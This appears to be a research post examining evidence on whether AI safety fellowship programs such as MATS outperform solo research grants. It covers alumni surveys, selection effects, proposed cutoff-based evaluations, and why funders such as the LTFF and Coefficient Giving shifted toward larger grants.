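Most people who finish MATS continue working in AI safety, and most publish something. Nobody knows how many would have done so anyway, because MATS has never published a comparison with similar applicants it turned away. Comparing alumni with solo researchers also works poorly, because many alumni went on to do research on their own.

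### Where MATS alumni went

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, meaning research on making AI systems share human aims or on containing them if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

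MATS originally gave that last figure as 7%. It then removed two people who hadn't finished the program by the cutoff date, and noted that two others had responded too late to be in the data. Counting the two late responses would make the figure 3 of 74, or about 4%.

The people who didn't answer could change the results much more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni. Among the respondents, 56 people, or 78%, were doing alignment work, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have drifted away from a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so 78% is probably too high for those who didn't answer.

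Newer figures come from recruiting material. In 2025, MATS advertised that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. MATS repeated both percentages for the same alumni when it recruited for autumn 2026, so it probably reused the old figures. MATS did not define AI safety work in either notice, or give the share of alumni working independently.

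Christopher Clay, an outsider, got a similar result in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*. He collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety. He called the estimate directional because he had worked quickly and had no formal definition of AI safety work. He also found that 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship, so one person's career can raise the success rates of several programs.

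Solo grants and mentored programs also overlap in the people they support. In the 2024 survey, 21 of the 56 alumni doing alignment work were doing it independently, so a comparison of MATS researchers with solo researchers would have to count them in both groups or pick one arbitrarily. Marius Hobbhahn had a 2022 LTFF grant to do safety research alongside his doctorate, according to Asya Bergal. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without MATS. An evaluator could reasonably give the LTFF some credit for Apollo too.

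### Five months after the 2024 extension

The 36 participants who continued from April to July 2024 had more time than most to produce something. MATS surveyed 16 of them near the end of the extension and 18 about five months later. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage in the later survey by almost 6 points.

About 75% of participants published their research as a paper, blog post or code. It's less clear how many got a paper accepted at a conference. MATS says in one place that 57% of those who published did, which would be about 43% of the cohort, and in another that 57% of the whole cohort did.

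By December 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing doctorates and 17% had no paid work. MATS gives two figures for the share with jobs at safety organizations, 6% in its summary and about 17% later on, but both are lower than the share doing independent research.

Toward the end of the extension, almost all of those surveyed had hoped to join an existing safety organization, as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI) and then did so. One person got a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability, and an alumnus in the earlier survey had found short-term grants too stressful.

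Gleave had described solo grants as a bridge for people waiting for organizations to grow. These participants had already been through a mentored program, and many were still waiting. Mentoring can make someone a stronger candidate, but it doesn't create a job for them. Three of 18 people were without paid work, but the sample is so small that this is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

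### Publications

Publications are closer to research output than job titles are. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications*, part of an unsigned analysis of the program's records from May 2026, gives the number of alumni with at least one publication:

| Program | Main program only | Main program and extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
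| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

(Someone who took part more than once appears only under the latest program. The summer 2025 group had less than a year to publish.)

In every cohort, people who did the extension were more likely to have published. Overall, 75% of them had, compared with 59% of those who stopped after the main program. Several more months of paid research probably helped, but selection may also explain part of the gap, because mentors had endorsed the people who stayed and participants with promising results had more reason to apply. A minor workshop paper also counts the same as an important discovery in these figures. There is no matching count for the LTFF's solo grantees, so these rates can't show whether program participants published more than solo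 grantees did.

About 68% of alumni in MATS's 2024 survey had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the combined figure doesn't show how many chose only "possibly". Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better, while 24% said it had come out at least a month sooner.

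These answers are guesses about how respondents would have done without the program. Alumni can more reliably compare the parts of a program they attended. About 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. If they are right, a shared office might provide much of the benefit at a lower cost. Mentors with little time or experience generally helped least.

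### Open Philanthropy's career surveys

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Each survey covered a few hundred people, including staff at AI labs and safety organizations as well as promising newcomers. The team wanted to evaluate its own grants and inform the funder's view of capacity building.

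The 2020 survey can't reveal anything about MATS, which didn't exist yet. In 2023, respondents listed their top four influences without being given any options, and 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding, according to Bergal. The most common answers look like this:

| Influence | Respondents, of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
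| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| SERI MATS, as it was then called | 6 | 2% |

The 60% is therefore mostly about student groups, career advice and conferences, which bring people into the field. It's a reason to fund those things but has little bearing on whether someone already in the field should get a mentor or a solo grant.

The 2% doesn't count against MATS either, because only about 157 people had finished the program by the end of summer 2023 and many respondents had started their careers before it existed. If 12 respondents were alumni (a made-up number), half of them would have named it.

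Influence on a career is also different from research output. A program would get credit in the survey for persuading someone to work on AI safety, even if that person then did weak research. It would probably get no credit for greatly improving the experiments of someone who was already committed to the field.

People who attended a program and then left the field had little chance of being in the team's sample. One MATS alumnus told the program that the experience had been slightly negative, had made them feel they didn't belong in AI safety, and had slowed their involvement. If a workshop draws ten people into the field and puts off ten others, a survey of people in the field will miss the ten it put off. Respondents' answers also don't show what would have happened without the programs, because someone who credits a student group might have found the same ideas online a year later.

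### How selection alone can look like success

A selection effect is a difference in results caused by whom a program chose, not by what the program did for them. An example with invented numbers shows how large it can be. Suppose 400 people apply to a program that does nothing for its participants. Whether or not they get in, 100 strong candidates each have an 85% chance of working in AI safety two years later, and the other 300 each have a 15% chance. The program selects well, giving 54 of its 60 places to strong candidates.

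| | Strong candidates | Others | In AI safety after two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 6 | 47 | 78% |
| Rejected | 46 | 294 | 83 | 24% |

A program that did not help its participants could still report that 78% of its alumni work in AI safety, the same share as in the MATS survey, and that its alumni did three times as well as the people it rejected.

MATS is surely of some use, but selection effects among its participants should be large. It turns away most applicants, and 30% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters looked at how 17 programs measured their own results. None had published a comparison group,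 and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was one of the more open programs by that standard.

AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants before and after three of the camps. It identified those who did more safety research afterward, judged whether each would have done so without the camp, and compared the camp with LTFF grants for learning new skills as a way of producing researchers. This is close to the comparison a funder needs, but it depends on Arb's judgment of what would have happened without the camp, and Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested and may not have needed it.

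Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same. He also said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but published none of the results. The funder may therefore have had better evidence than the public does, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence dealt with selection.

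Kidd's main defense of MATS is that it aims to speed people up, because training a researcher takes a long time. He describes the alternative as junior researchers applying for funding, moving to a city with other safety researchers and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. He says many rejected applicants are very capable and have no better option than MATS, and that independent research is worse for them. Speeding people up by six months would be valuable to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, but counting who is still in the field years later wouldn't show that gain. An evaluator could still test for it by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field.

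Even a program that changes careers may help its participants more than it helps the field. Thomas-Walters points out that if an alumnus gets a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, the field gains at most a quicker search. This matters more for programs that lead to jobs than for solo grants, because a solo grantee doesn't take a post from someone else, though the grant money could have gone to another person.

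### Comparing applicants near the admission line

The rejected applicants whom Kidd praises would make a good comparison group. Applicants whom MATS barely accepted should be much like those it barely rejected, so if their careers later diverge, the program is a likely cause. In the formal version of this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot an outcome against applicants' scores and look for a jump at the acceptance cutoff.

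Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with past applicants. The main outcome would be whether an applicant was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be whether they had published. Both are often public, so the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on survey responses. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way.

The method works best if reviewers can't reliably rank applicants of similar quality, and there are good reasons to think they can't. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* points out that reviewers often have only a short form and a résumé, which don't reveal qualities such as judgment about which problems are worth studying. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), application materials explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings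 in three cohorts. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of those admitted.

Those figures probably overstate the noise, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. If nearly everyone admitted did well on a test, the small differences in their scores won't predict much, even if the test kept out many people who would have struggled.

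The evaluator's choice of cutoff also matters. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waitlist. The better comparison is between the last people to get offers and the first on the waitlist, preferably for the same mentor. The cutoff for reaching the final stage looks convenient because it used a single score, but mentors almost never ranked the people who barely cleared it, so nearly everyone on either side of it missed out on the program.

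One cohort is too small to reliably distinguish a program's effect from chance. Suppose a program compares 60 people who barely got in with 60 who barely missed out, and after 18 months 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are working in AI safety. The 15-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 32 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Combining five such cohorts would narrow the interval to between 8 and 22 points. Thomas-Walters therefore favors pooling data from several programs, though this makes it harder to find out which of them works.

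A staff member of ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that such a study would look at the wrong people. The staff member roughly estimated that the best three of fifteen participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and said those three are never near the admissions cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference for people near the cutoff. Nobody offered any data. The study would help show whether MATS should take 130 people instead of 120, but it would be weaker evidence about whether MATS should exist.

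Randomly choosing among strong applicants would be more informative. Kidd opposed this because mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own participants, and a worse match could waste their time. He also said the most important results, such as new organizations, appear 6 to 18 months after the program. Thomas-Walters suggests looking back at past applicants. Mentors then wouldn't have to work with anyone they hadn't chosen, and the 18 months have already passed for the older cohorts.

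None of these designs quite compares mentoring with working alone, because applicants who don't get into MATS may join another program, start a doctorate or take a job. To make the comparison that funders care about, someone would have to take applicants near the admissions cutoff and randomly offer half of them a place and the other half the same money to do research alone. At MATS's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, paying 60 people to work alone would cost about $2.4 million, less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

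### Evidence from other sciences

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied biomedical researchers who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* compares applicants near the funding cutoff who won a fellowship with those who didn't. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%.

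This is good evidence that supporting an early-career researcher can raise output, but it suggests that dramatic gains are unlikely. It's weaker evidence for mentoring, because both groups had much the same access to supervision. Applicants for these fellowships need a sponsor who will supervise their training, and many of those who were turned down could still do a postdoc with other money. The result might apply better to the question of whether to fund a junior researcher at all, although AI safety has fewer alternative sources of money and supervision, so a grant could have a larger effect there.

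In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied Dutch grants for recent PhDs. Over the following eight years, people just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as people just below it. The researchers found no evidence that this was due to what the winners had achieved with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because the people who missed out applied less often afterward. So if MATS alumni who were barely admitted later won more grants than applicants who narrowly missed out, that wouldn't show they had become better researchers. An evaluator would also have to assess both groups' work, ideally without knowing who had been in the program.

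*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), by Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, uses records of nearly 40,000 scientists. It compares students whose mentors later won major prizes with students whose mentors had similar track records at the time but didn't go on to win. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach similar distinction.

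All of these students had mentors, usually for years, so the study shows how much it may matter who the mentor is, but not how people do without one. Matching also can't rule out that the best students ended up with the best mentors. Still, the study gives MATS some support for being selective about mentors, and suggests that a program that expands by adding weaker mentors may get worse results per person.

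The most successful students in that study tended to work on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. If AI safety is similar, some researchers might do better with a few months of close guidance followed by independent work than with either alone. A solo grant to someone leaving MATS would be one way to fund the independent work.

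## What besides productivity pushed funders toward programs and organizations?

Funders had no good data on whether researchers get more done in programs than alone, but they had other reasons to make larger grants. Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff have time to give away. The LTFF ran short of money after November 2022, while applications were rising. Some research needs more computing and engineering than a typical solo grant covers. Oliver Habryka has also accused Open Philanthropy of avoiding people who might embarrass it. Some of these reasons are much better documented than others, and they applied in different years.

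### Grantmakers' time

In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one of the LTFF's managers estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, and that Open Philanthropy's community-building team made 350 to 450 grants with seven or eight people. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about 12 hours per LTFF grant and 38 per Open Philanthropy grant, including time spent on rejected applications. The second figure probably overstates the time a small grant would take, because Open Philanthropy's grants were usually much larger and its staff had other duties.

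Suppose a funder wants to support 100 researchers, and that assessing one large program takes 200 hours (an invented figure):

| Method | Funder's staff hours | Hours per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 solo grants at the LTFF's pace | 1,200 | 12 |
| 100 solo grants at Open Philanthropy's pace | 3,750 | 38 |
| One grant to a program with 100 places | 200 | 2 |

Even if the program took 1,000 hours to assess, the funder would still spend less time per researcher than the LTFF did.

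Funding a program also saves grantmakers the time it takes to choose researchers themselves. MATS takes around 100 people per cohort and admits 4–7% of applicants (Hazell, 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*), which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants each time. The LTFF spent about 3.6 hours per application. At that pace, choosing one MATS cohort would keep three to five grantmakers busy for a year. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were doing this work full-time. A grant to MATS leaves the choice to its staff and mentors, who know the research and will have to work with the people they pick.

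Coefficient Giving says it is short of grantmakers, not money. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, wrote in 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that making one fewer hire usually left those millions unspent for another year (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*). Giving away $30 million in a year through solo grants of $34,000, the LTFF's average, would mean making about 880 grants, which would take five people at the LTFF's pace.

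Muehlhauser and Hazell were both trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so all of them had reason to stress the shortage. But Hazell also said he regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Lundin said that large funders can rarely evaluate small grants or reply within weeks.

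In the 2023 discussion, Asya Bergal, who worked at both funders, already described many of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers as extremely short of time. She estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. Another LTFF manager expected that if the rest applied, most would wait months for an answer or be told that nobody had time to review their applications.

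Rebecca Kagan, however, wrote in response to Bergal's reflections that a lack of time made LTFF managers *more* likely to fund individuals, because new organizations took longer to assess. Both accounts can be right, because the two funders had very different amounts to spend. The LTFF gave away about $3,000 per hour of staff time, which it could do with small grants to people its managers already knew, while a grantmaker who moves $30 million a year has to give away $15,000 an hour.

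Saving staff time can't be Coefficient Giving's only motive, either. According to Hazell, it paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking, which includes identifying a missing organization and persuading someone to found it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. Coefficient Giving was willing to use staff time, its scarcest resource, to create organizations, so it must also have thought the field needed them.

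In the EA Funds announcement of the LTFF's closure, Caleb Parikh, the fund's last lead, put more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important things that others had overlooked than on more hours of evaluation.

### The LTFF's shortage of money

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, shut down. Bergal wrote that the LTFF then received more applications and that its decisions became harder because the field had less money. Most of the LTFF's managers were working only 3 to 10 hours a week, and one was overwhelmed with the aftermath of the collapse. Donations were also falling. The LTFF responded by raising the score an application needed for funding.

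In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the LTFF a fixed grant. For six months it would instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to a limit. The LTFF thought it could spend $1 million a month on projects that deserved funding. It expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving it about $640,000 short each month.

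The appeal for donations had raised about $1.1 million by mid-September, or $3.3 million with the match, according to Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023). That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month for six months, a little over half the target.

The managers wanted to fund many of the people they were turning away. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many MATS participants were applying for money to continue their research. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had reviewed, but the fund was on track to support far fewer. The managers said this in a fundraising appeal, so they had a reason to be enthusiastic. Even so, their statements make it seem unlikely that the fund cut back because they were disappointed with solo researchers.

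Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the change were that it and EA Funds wanted the field to depend less on one funder and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. These reasons had little to do with individuals. Claire Zabel, the program officer responsible, warned donors not to read the donation match as a strong endorsement of the fund. She said the money would otherwise probably go to Open Philanthropy's other grants in the same area.

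The match may not have reduced Open Philanthropy's support at first. Open Philanthropy probably supplied $4 million to $5 million of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the fund received the full $3.5 million match within about four months. Open Philanthropy also records two grants to EA Funds after May 2023, totaling $5,026,513, for the LTFF, a sister fund and operating costs. So the shortage in late 2023 was probably caused more by falling donations and rising demand than by the new terms. The longer-term effect could have been larger, because Open Philanthropy had not committed to anything beyond the six months.

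A shortage of money explains why fewer people got solo grants in 2023, but it doesn't explain a preference for programs. The higher bar for funding applied to organizations too, and solo work remained the largest category on the fund's 2023–2024 grant list. If a shortage caused the shift to programs, solo grants should also recover once money returns.

### Why didn't more money bring solo grants back?

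Funding did recover. In 2017, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, which got the 2025 figure privately from the funder. (Coefficient Giving's published figure of $351 million may leave out some grants.) Its giving across all causes grew too. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. By September 2026, it was on track to give away $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

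Yet the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which both let small donors support this work, announced in 2026 that they were closing, according to Giving What We Can. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million, so it wasn't closing for lack of money.

Solo grants didn't rebound partly because the new money went to Coefficient Giving rather than the LTFF. The LTFF had depended on individual donors and Open Philanthropy's contributions, and Coefficient Giving didn't have to pass any of its growing budget on to it. Coefficient Giving had to spend the money through its own staff, who were already short of time. When a funder's budget grows fivefold without a similar increase in staff, a $34,000 grant becomes less attractive, even if the funder thinks as well of the applicant as before.

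Funders also changed their minds about what the field lacked. In 2020, Gleave justified solo grants partly by the shortage of places at organizations, which a funder with little money could do little to fix. A funder with $1 billion can pay for new organizations. Lundin notes that much early-stage funding now starts with a funder's idea of what should exist, and the funder then looks for someone to build it. This search is unlikely to find people with unusual research ideas of their own.

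The shortage may have had a lasting effect by leading MATS to arrange money for extensions itself, which it was doing by early 2025. MATS participants were among the people the LTFF struggled to fund in 2023, and MATS may have wanted to protect participants from another shortage, but it hasn't given that as the reason. There is also no count of solo grants in 2025 and 2026 to show how many researchers still received money directly.

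### Computing, engineering and teams

Many AI safety experiments now cost more than the researcher's living expenses. At MATS, a winter fellow's computing budget can exceed the stipend, and six months of computing at that rate would cost $48,000, well above the LTFF's average solo grant. Large experiments may also need engineers to keep the software and machines running, and researchers on a team can share those engineers.

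But a funder can pay for a researcher's computing without requiring the researcher to have an employer, as the LTFF did for Joshua Clymer. Researchers can also share machines across institutions. Linch lists a $50,000 grant from the LTFF's sister fund to Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma for computing infrastructure and support for safety researchers. Their project grew into Hofvarpnir Studios, which supplied computing to Jacob Steinhardt's lab and another research center at Berkeley. High computing costs are therefore a reason to make larger grants or build shared facilities, but only sometimes a reason to put researchers on one organization's staff.

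If costs were the main cause of the shift, funders should have kept supporting theorists working alone while moving experimental researchers into organizations. John Wentworth's large grant for theoretical research fits that pattern, but it's only one grant. The Foresight Institute's preference for projects that rely on AI over those with large teams counts against the cost explanation. Rising costs are consistent with the growth of spending on organizations in 2025 and 2026, but none of the funders discussed here cited costs as the reason for supporting fewer people directly.

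### Caution about reputation

Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, avoided grants that might make it or its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, look weird. He thought it also avoided those that could use up its political capital with allies such as the Democratic Party, government departments or AI companies. In his view, its staff often wanted to make weirder grants than Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, would accept. He warned people not to quit a job for one year of Open Philanthropy funding, because a second year might depend on fitting these preferences.

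Habryka described some of this as speculation about motives that people had reason to hide, though he was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake, since he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which he said could no longer get money from the funder. One critic said he had offered few specifics beyond Lightcone and right-leaning figures. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had also withdrawn from work on the possible moral status of AI systems and on the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals.

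Others disagreed about how far the problem went. Habryka guessed that Redwood Research could no longer get funding, but someone at Redwood disputed this and was right. According to Smith, Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Hazell confirmed that funders' preferences sometimes stop grantmakers from supporting work they think is good. He said this hadn't been a huge issue for him in two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, though he knew others for whom it had been much worse. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that "being weird is a cost", but that supporting unpopular causes with strong ethical arguments was a natural role for philanthropy.

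An Open Philanthropy staff member gave a more ordinary explanation for the short grants Habryka warned about, replying that career transition grants were one-off by default because they were meant for transitions. The staff member guessed that most recipients found paid positions within a year. When the program paid for independent research, staff sometimes told grantees that a renewal was unlikely. This suggests that the program wasn't designed for long careers outside organizations, whatever the funder thought about controversy.

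Even if Habryka is right, caution about reputation doesn't clearly favor organizations. He listed MIRI, Lightcone and the LTFF itself, along with independent researchers, among those who could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. A controversial organization could embarrass a funder more than an unknown person studying interpretability would.

Linch links reputation to employment more clearly, arguing that EA Funds has less control over its grantees than the head of an organization has over staff, and so is less able to stop them from publishing dangerous information or damaging the movement's reputation. The same appeal warned donors that small grants might keep talented people out of better jobs in technology, policy or academia. This second warning is about productivity, and the appeal gave no data to support it. Both warnings were reasons for donors to hesitate, but they don't show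 why a funder rejected a particular applicant.

Linch reports that Open Philanthropy separated from the LTFF partly to limit the reputational risk of its ties to EA Funds. But it matched donations generously at first, so this caution can't explain much of the 2023 funding squeeze.

### Which explanations are documented?

Evidence that a pressure existed isn't enough to show that it moved money away from individuals:

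| Explanation | Did the pressure exist? | Did it favor programs and organizations? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers' time | Yes, as funders' own staff have said since 2023 | Yes for large grants over small ones; the link to programs is an inference | 2023 onward, and especially 2025–2026 |
| The LTFF's shortage of money | Yes, with monthly figures | No, it reduced grants of every kind | Late 2022 to early 2024 |
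| Research costs | Yes for some experiments | Conjecture | 2025–2026, if at all |
| Caution about reputation | Yes, but people dispute how much | Conjecture | Unclear |

Grantmakers' shortage of time best explains why so much of the new money went out in large grants, and the LTFF's shortage of money best explains why solo grants became harder to get in 2023. Both explanations could hold even if funders didn't believe that people do worse research alone, though some grantmakers, including Gleave and Thomas Larsen, did believe that.

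## What is lost when fewer researchers are funded to work alone?

A funder that pays for a program saves time by letting mentors choose the researchers. Critics worry that mentors leave out ideas that no senior researcher is pursuing and people who can't fit their lives around a program. Some of this loss is real, but solo grants protected against it less than the critics suggest, because most were small and their funders also preferred familiar topics.

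### New research directions

MATS picks its mentors first and then finds people to work on their projects, so most participants learn a kind of research that someone is already doing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment theorist, objected to this in a 2024 comment on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a MATS report on the skills that employers and funders wanted. He compared most current research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Experiments on today's AI models are easier to do and to fund, but he thought they weren't getting closer to the central difficulties of making a much more capable mind safe. He wanted funders to move a lot of money from existing research to talented newcomers who would tackle those difficulties independently.

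The MATS report gave him some support. Funders of independent researchers had told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a fairly small number of promising existing directions, such as the MATS mentors' own agendas, rather than many speculative new ones. But if these funders preferred familiar directions even from people working alone, the growth of programs can't be the only cause of the narrowing, and a return to solo grants wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

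Benson-Tilsen suspected that funders pick up such preferences from thousands of small conversations about what is important. Newcomers see no money for starting from scratch, so few of them propose it, and funders then see little demand for it. He acknowledged that he was assuming funders decide this way.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the report described the jobs and funding that existed, not what ought to exist. He agreed that there were few openings for theorists whose work didn't start from current AI systems. But MATS had supported several such approaches, including those of Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and would have liked more mentors in this area.

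MATS also credits its participants with helping to develop newer agendas. One is gradient routing, a way to train a model so that particular abilities end up in particular parts of it. Another is the attempt to formalize "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would all tend to learn. The LTFF had paid Wentworth to study that idea on his own in May 2021, before MATS existed. MATS says it incubated sparse autoencoders too, but Logan Smith worked on them with LTFF grants while his coauthor Hoagy Cunningham was at MATS.

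Mentored programs can spread unusual ideas once a mentor has them. Wentworth could offer MATS participants an unusual agenda partly because a funder had earlier paid him to develop it without a supervisor. If funders stop supporting such work, program organizers might not notice the effect for years, until they look for mentors with new agendas and find fewer.

### What a count of fellowship projects can show

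One way to check how narrow the programs are is to look at the project lists they publish. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects projects and mentor streams from the lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labels each with research themes. Garg, who had been applying for research positions in the field, saw each project as a bet on what newcomers should learn to do.

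A count like this can show which subjects a newcomer could study with a mentor that year. If a subject is missing from all four lists, someone who wants to pursue it has to find another program, an employer or money to work alone.

The count is less informative about how original the research is. A routine extension of an old interpretability method and an entirely new approach to interpretability would get the same label. A project can also have several labels. On SPAR's list of 137 projects for spring 2026, one on detecting deception inside AI models appears under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

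Projects also differ in size. Suppose a part-time program lists 137 projects, each with three people working 10 hours a week, and a full-time program lists 50 streams, each with two people working 40 hours a week. (These staffing figures are invented.) The part-time program has 73% of the listed projects but only about half of the hours. If the two programs favor different subjects, a count of projects will misstate how much time people spend on each subject.

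To test Benson-Tilsen's objection, someone would also have to label solo grants in the same way. The 53 on the LTFF's 2023–2024 list would be a good start. Smith and Joseph Bloom both used solo grants for interpretability, already a popular subject at MATS, so solo researchers don't always choose new subjects. Even if solo researchers did cover more subjects, a funder would still have to decide whether the extra ones were worth studying.

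### Three years with no questions asked

Benson-Tilsen believed it was hard for a smart young person to get funding by saying they wanted to spend three years thinking about alignment from scratch. The grant he had in mind would pay a year's salary, with a review before any renewal.

Kidd thought it sounded a lot like a PhD. He liked Adam Gleave's description of an exploratory doctorate in AI safety, in which a student with a hands-off advisor gets three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas. Kidd offered to consider funding such students with money he could give away through the platform Manifund.

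Benson-Tilsen thought this would work only for students who didn't care what anyone around them thought, including their advisor. He knew a little about roughly a dozen professors on a public list of academics interested in existential risk from AI, and guessed that one or two of them would really allow that much freedom. Another commenter would recommend three or four professors, provided they agreed in advance that the student wouldn't have to publish.

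Kidd said that even if he had far more money to give out, he wasn't sure no-questions-asked stipends would be the right choice. Recipients might lack adequate mentors, useful feedback, other support, or access to the most advanced AI models if they needed it.

Feedback seems the hardest of these to supply. Benson-Tilsen favored philosophy, mathematics and careful introspection over experiments, and he argued that no existing journal, conference or group of professors could judge progress on the core problems. If so, it's unclear who could do the review after the first year. A funder that can't tell a promising unfinished theory from a hopeless one will probably ask people it trusts, as Oliver Habryka did when he recommended $100,000 for Kosoy after reading little of her main research. That would restore the reliance on the community's opinion that Benson-Tilsen wanted to escape.

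One commenter in the debate also doubted that thinking from scratch was the best way to find new directions, but still wanted at least a few people to try it. The commenter argued that the hard parts of a research problem, like those of a mountain climb, may not be the ones that look hard from far away, and that useful research often starts when someone tries something very simple and gets a surprising result.

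Paying ten independent researchers $100,000 a year each for three years would cost $3 million, or about 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 alone. Finding ten people and deciding after a year which of them to keep paying is harder than covering the cost.

### Long grants in other sciences

The best-known evidence that freedom helps researchers is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which reviewed progress more often and expected more specific results. The Hughes scientists produced more high-impact papers, but also more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. We would expect this if freedom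 led them to take more risks.

But Hughes grants were also larger, so the extra time and freedom may not explain the whole effect. According to the blog Nintil, the reported effect may be too large to be true. The blog also notes that the institute funds a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself was unsure how well the model would scale.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 major US research institutions how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and varied its size and length at random to isolate their effects. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

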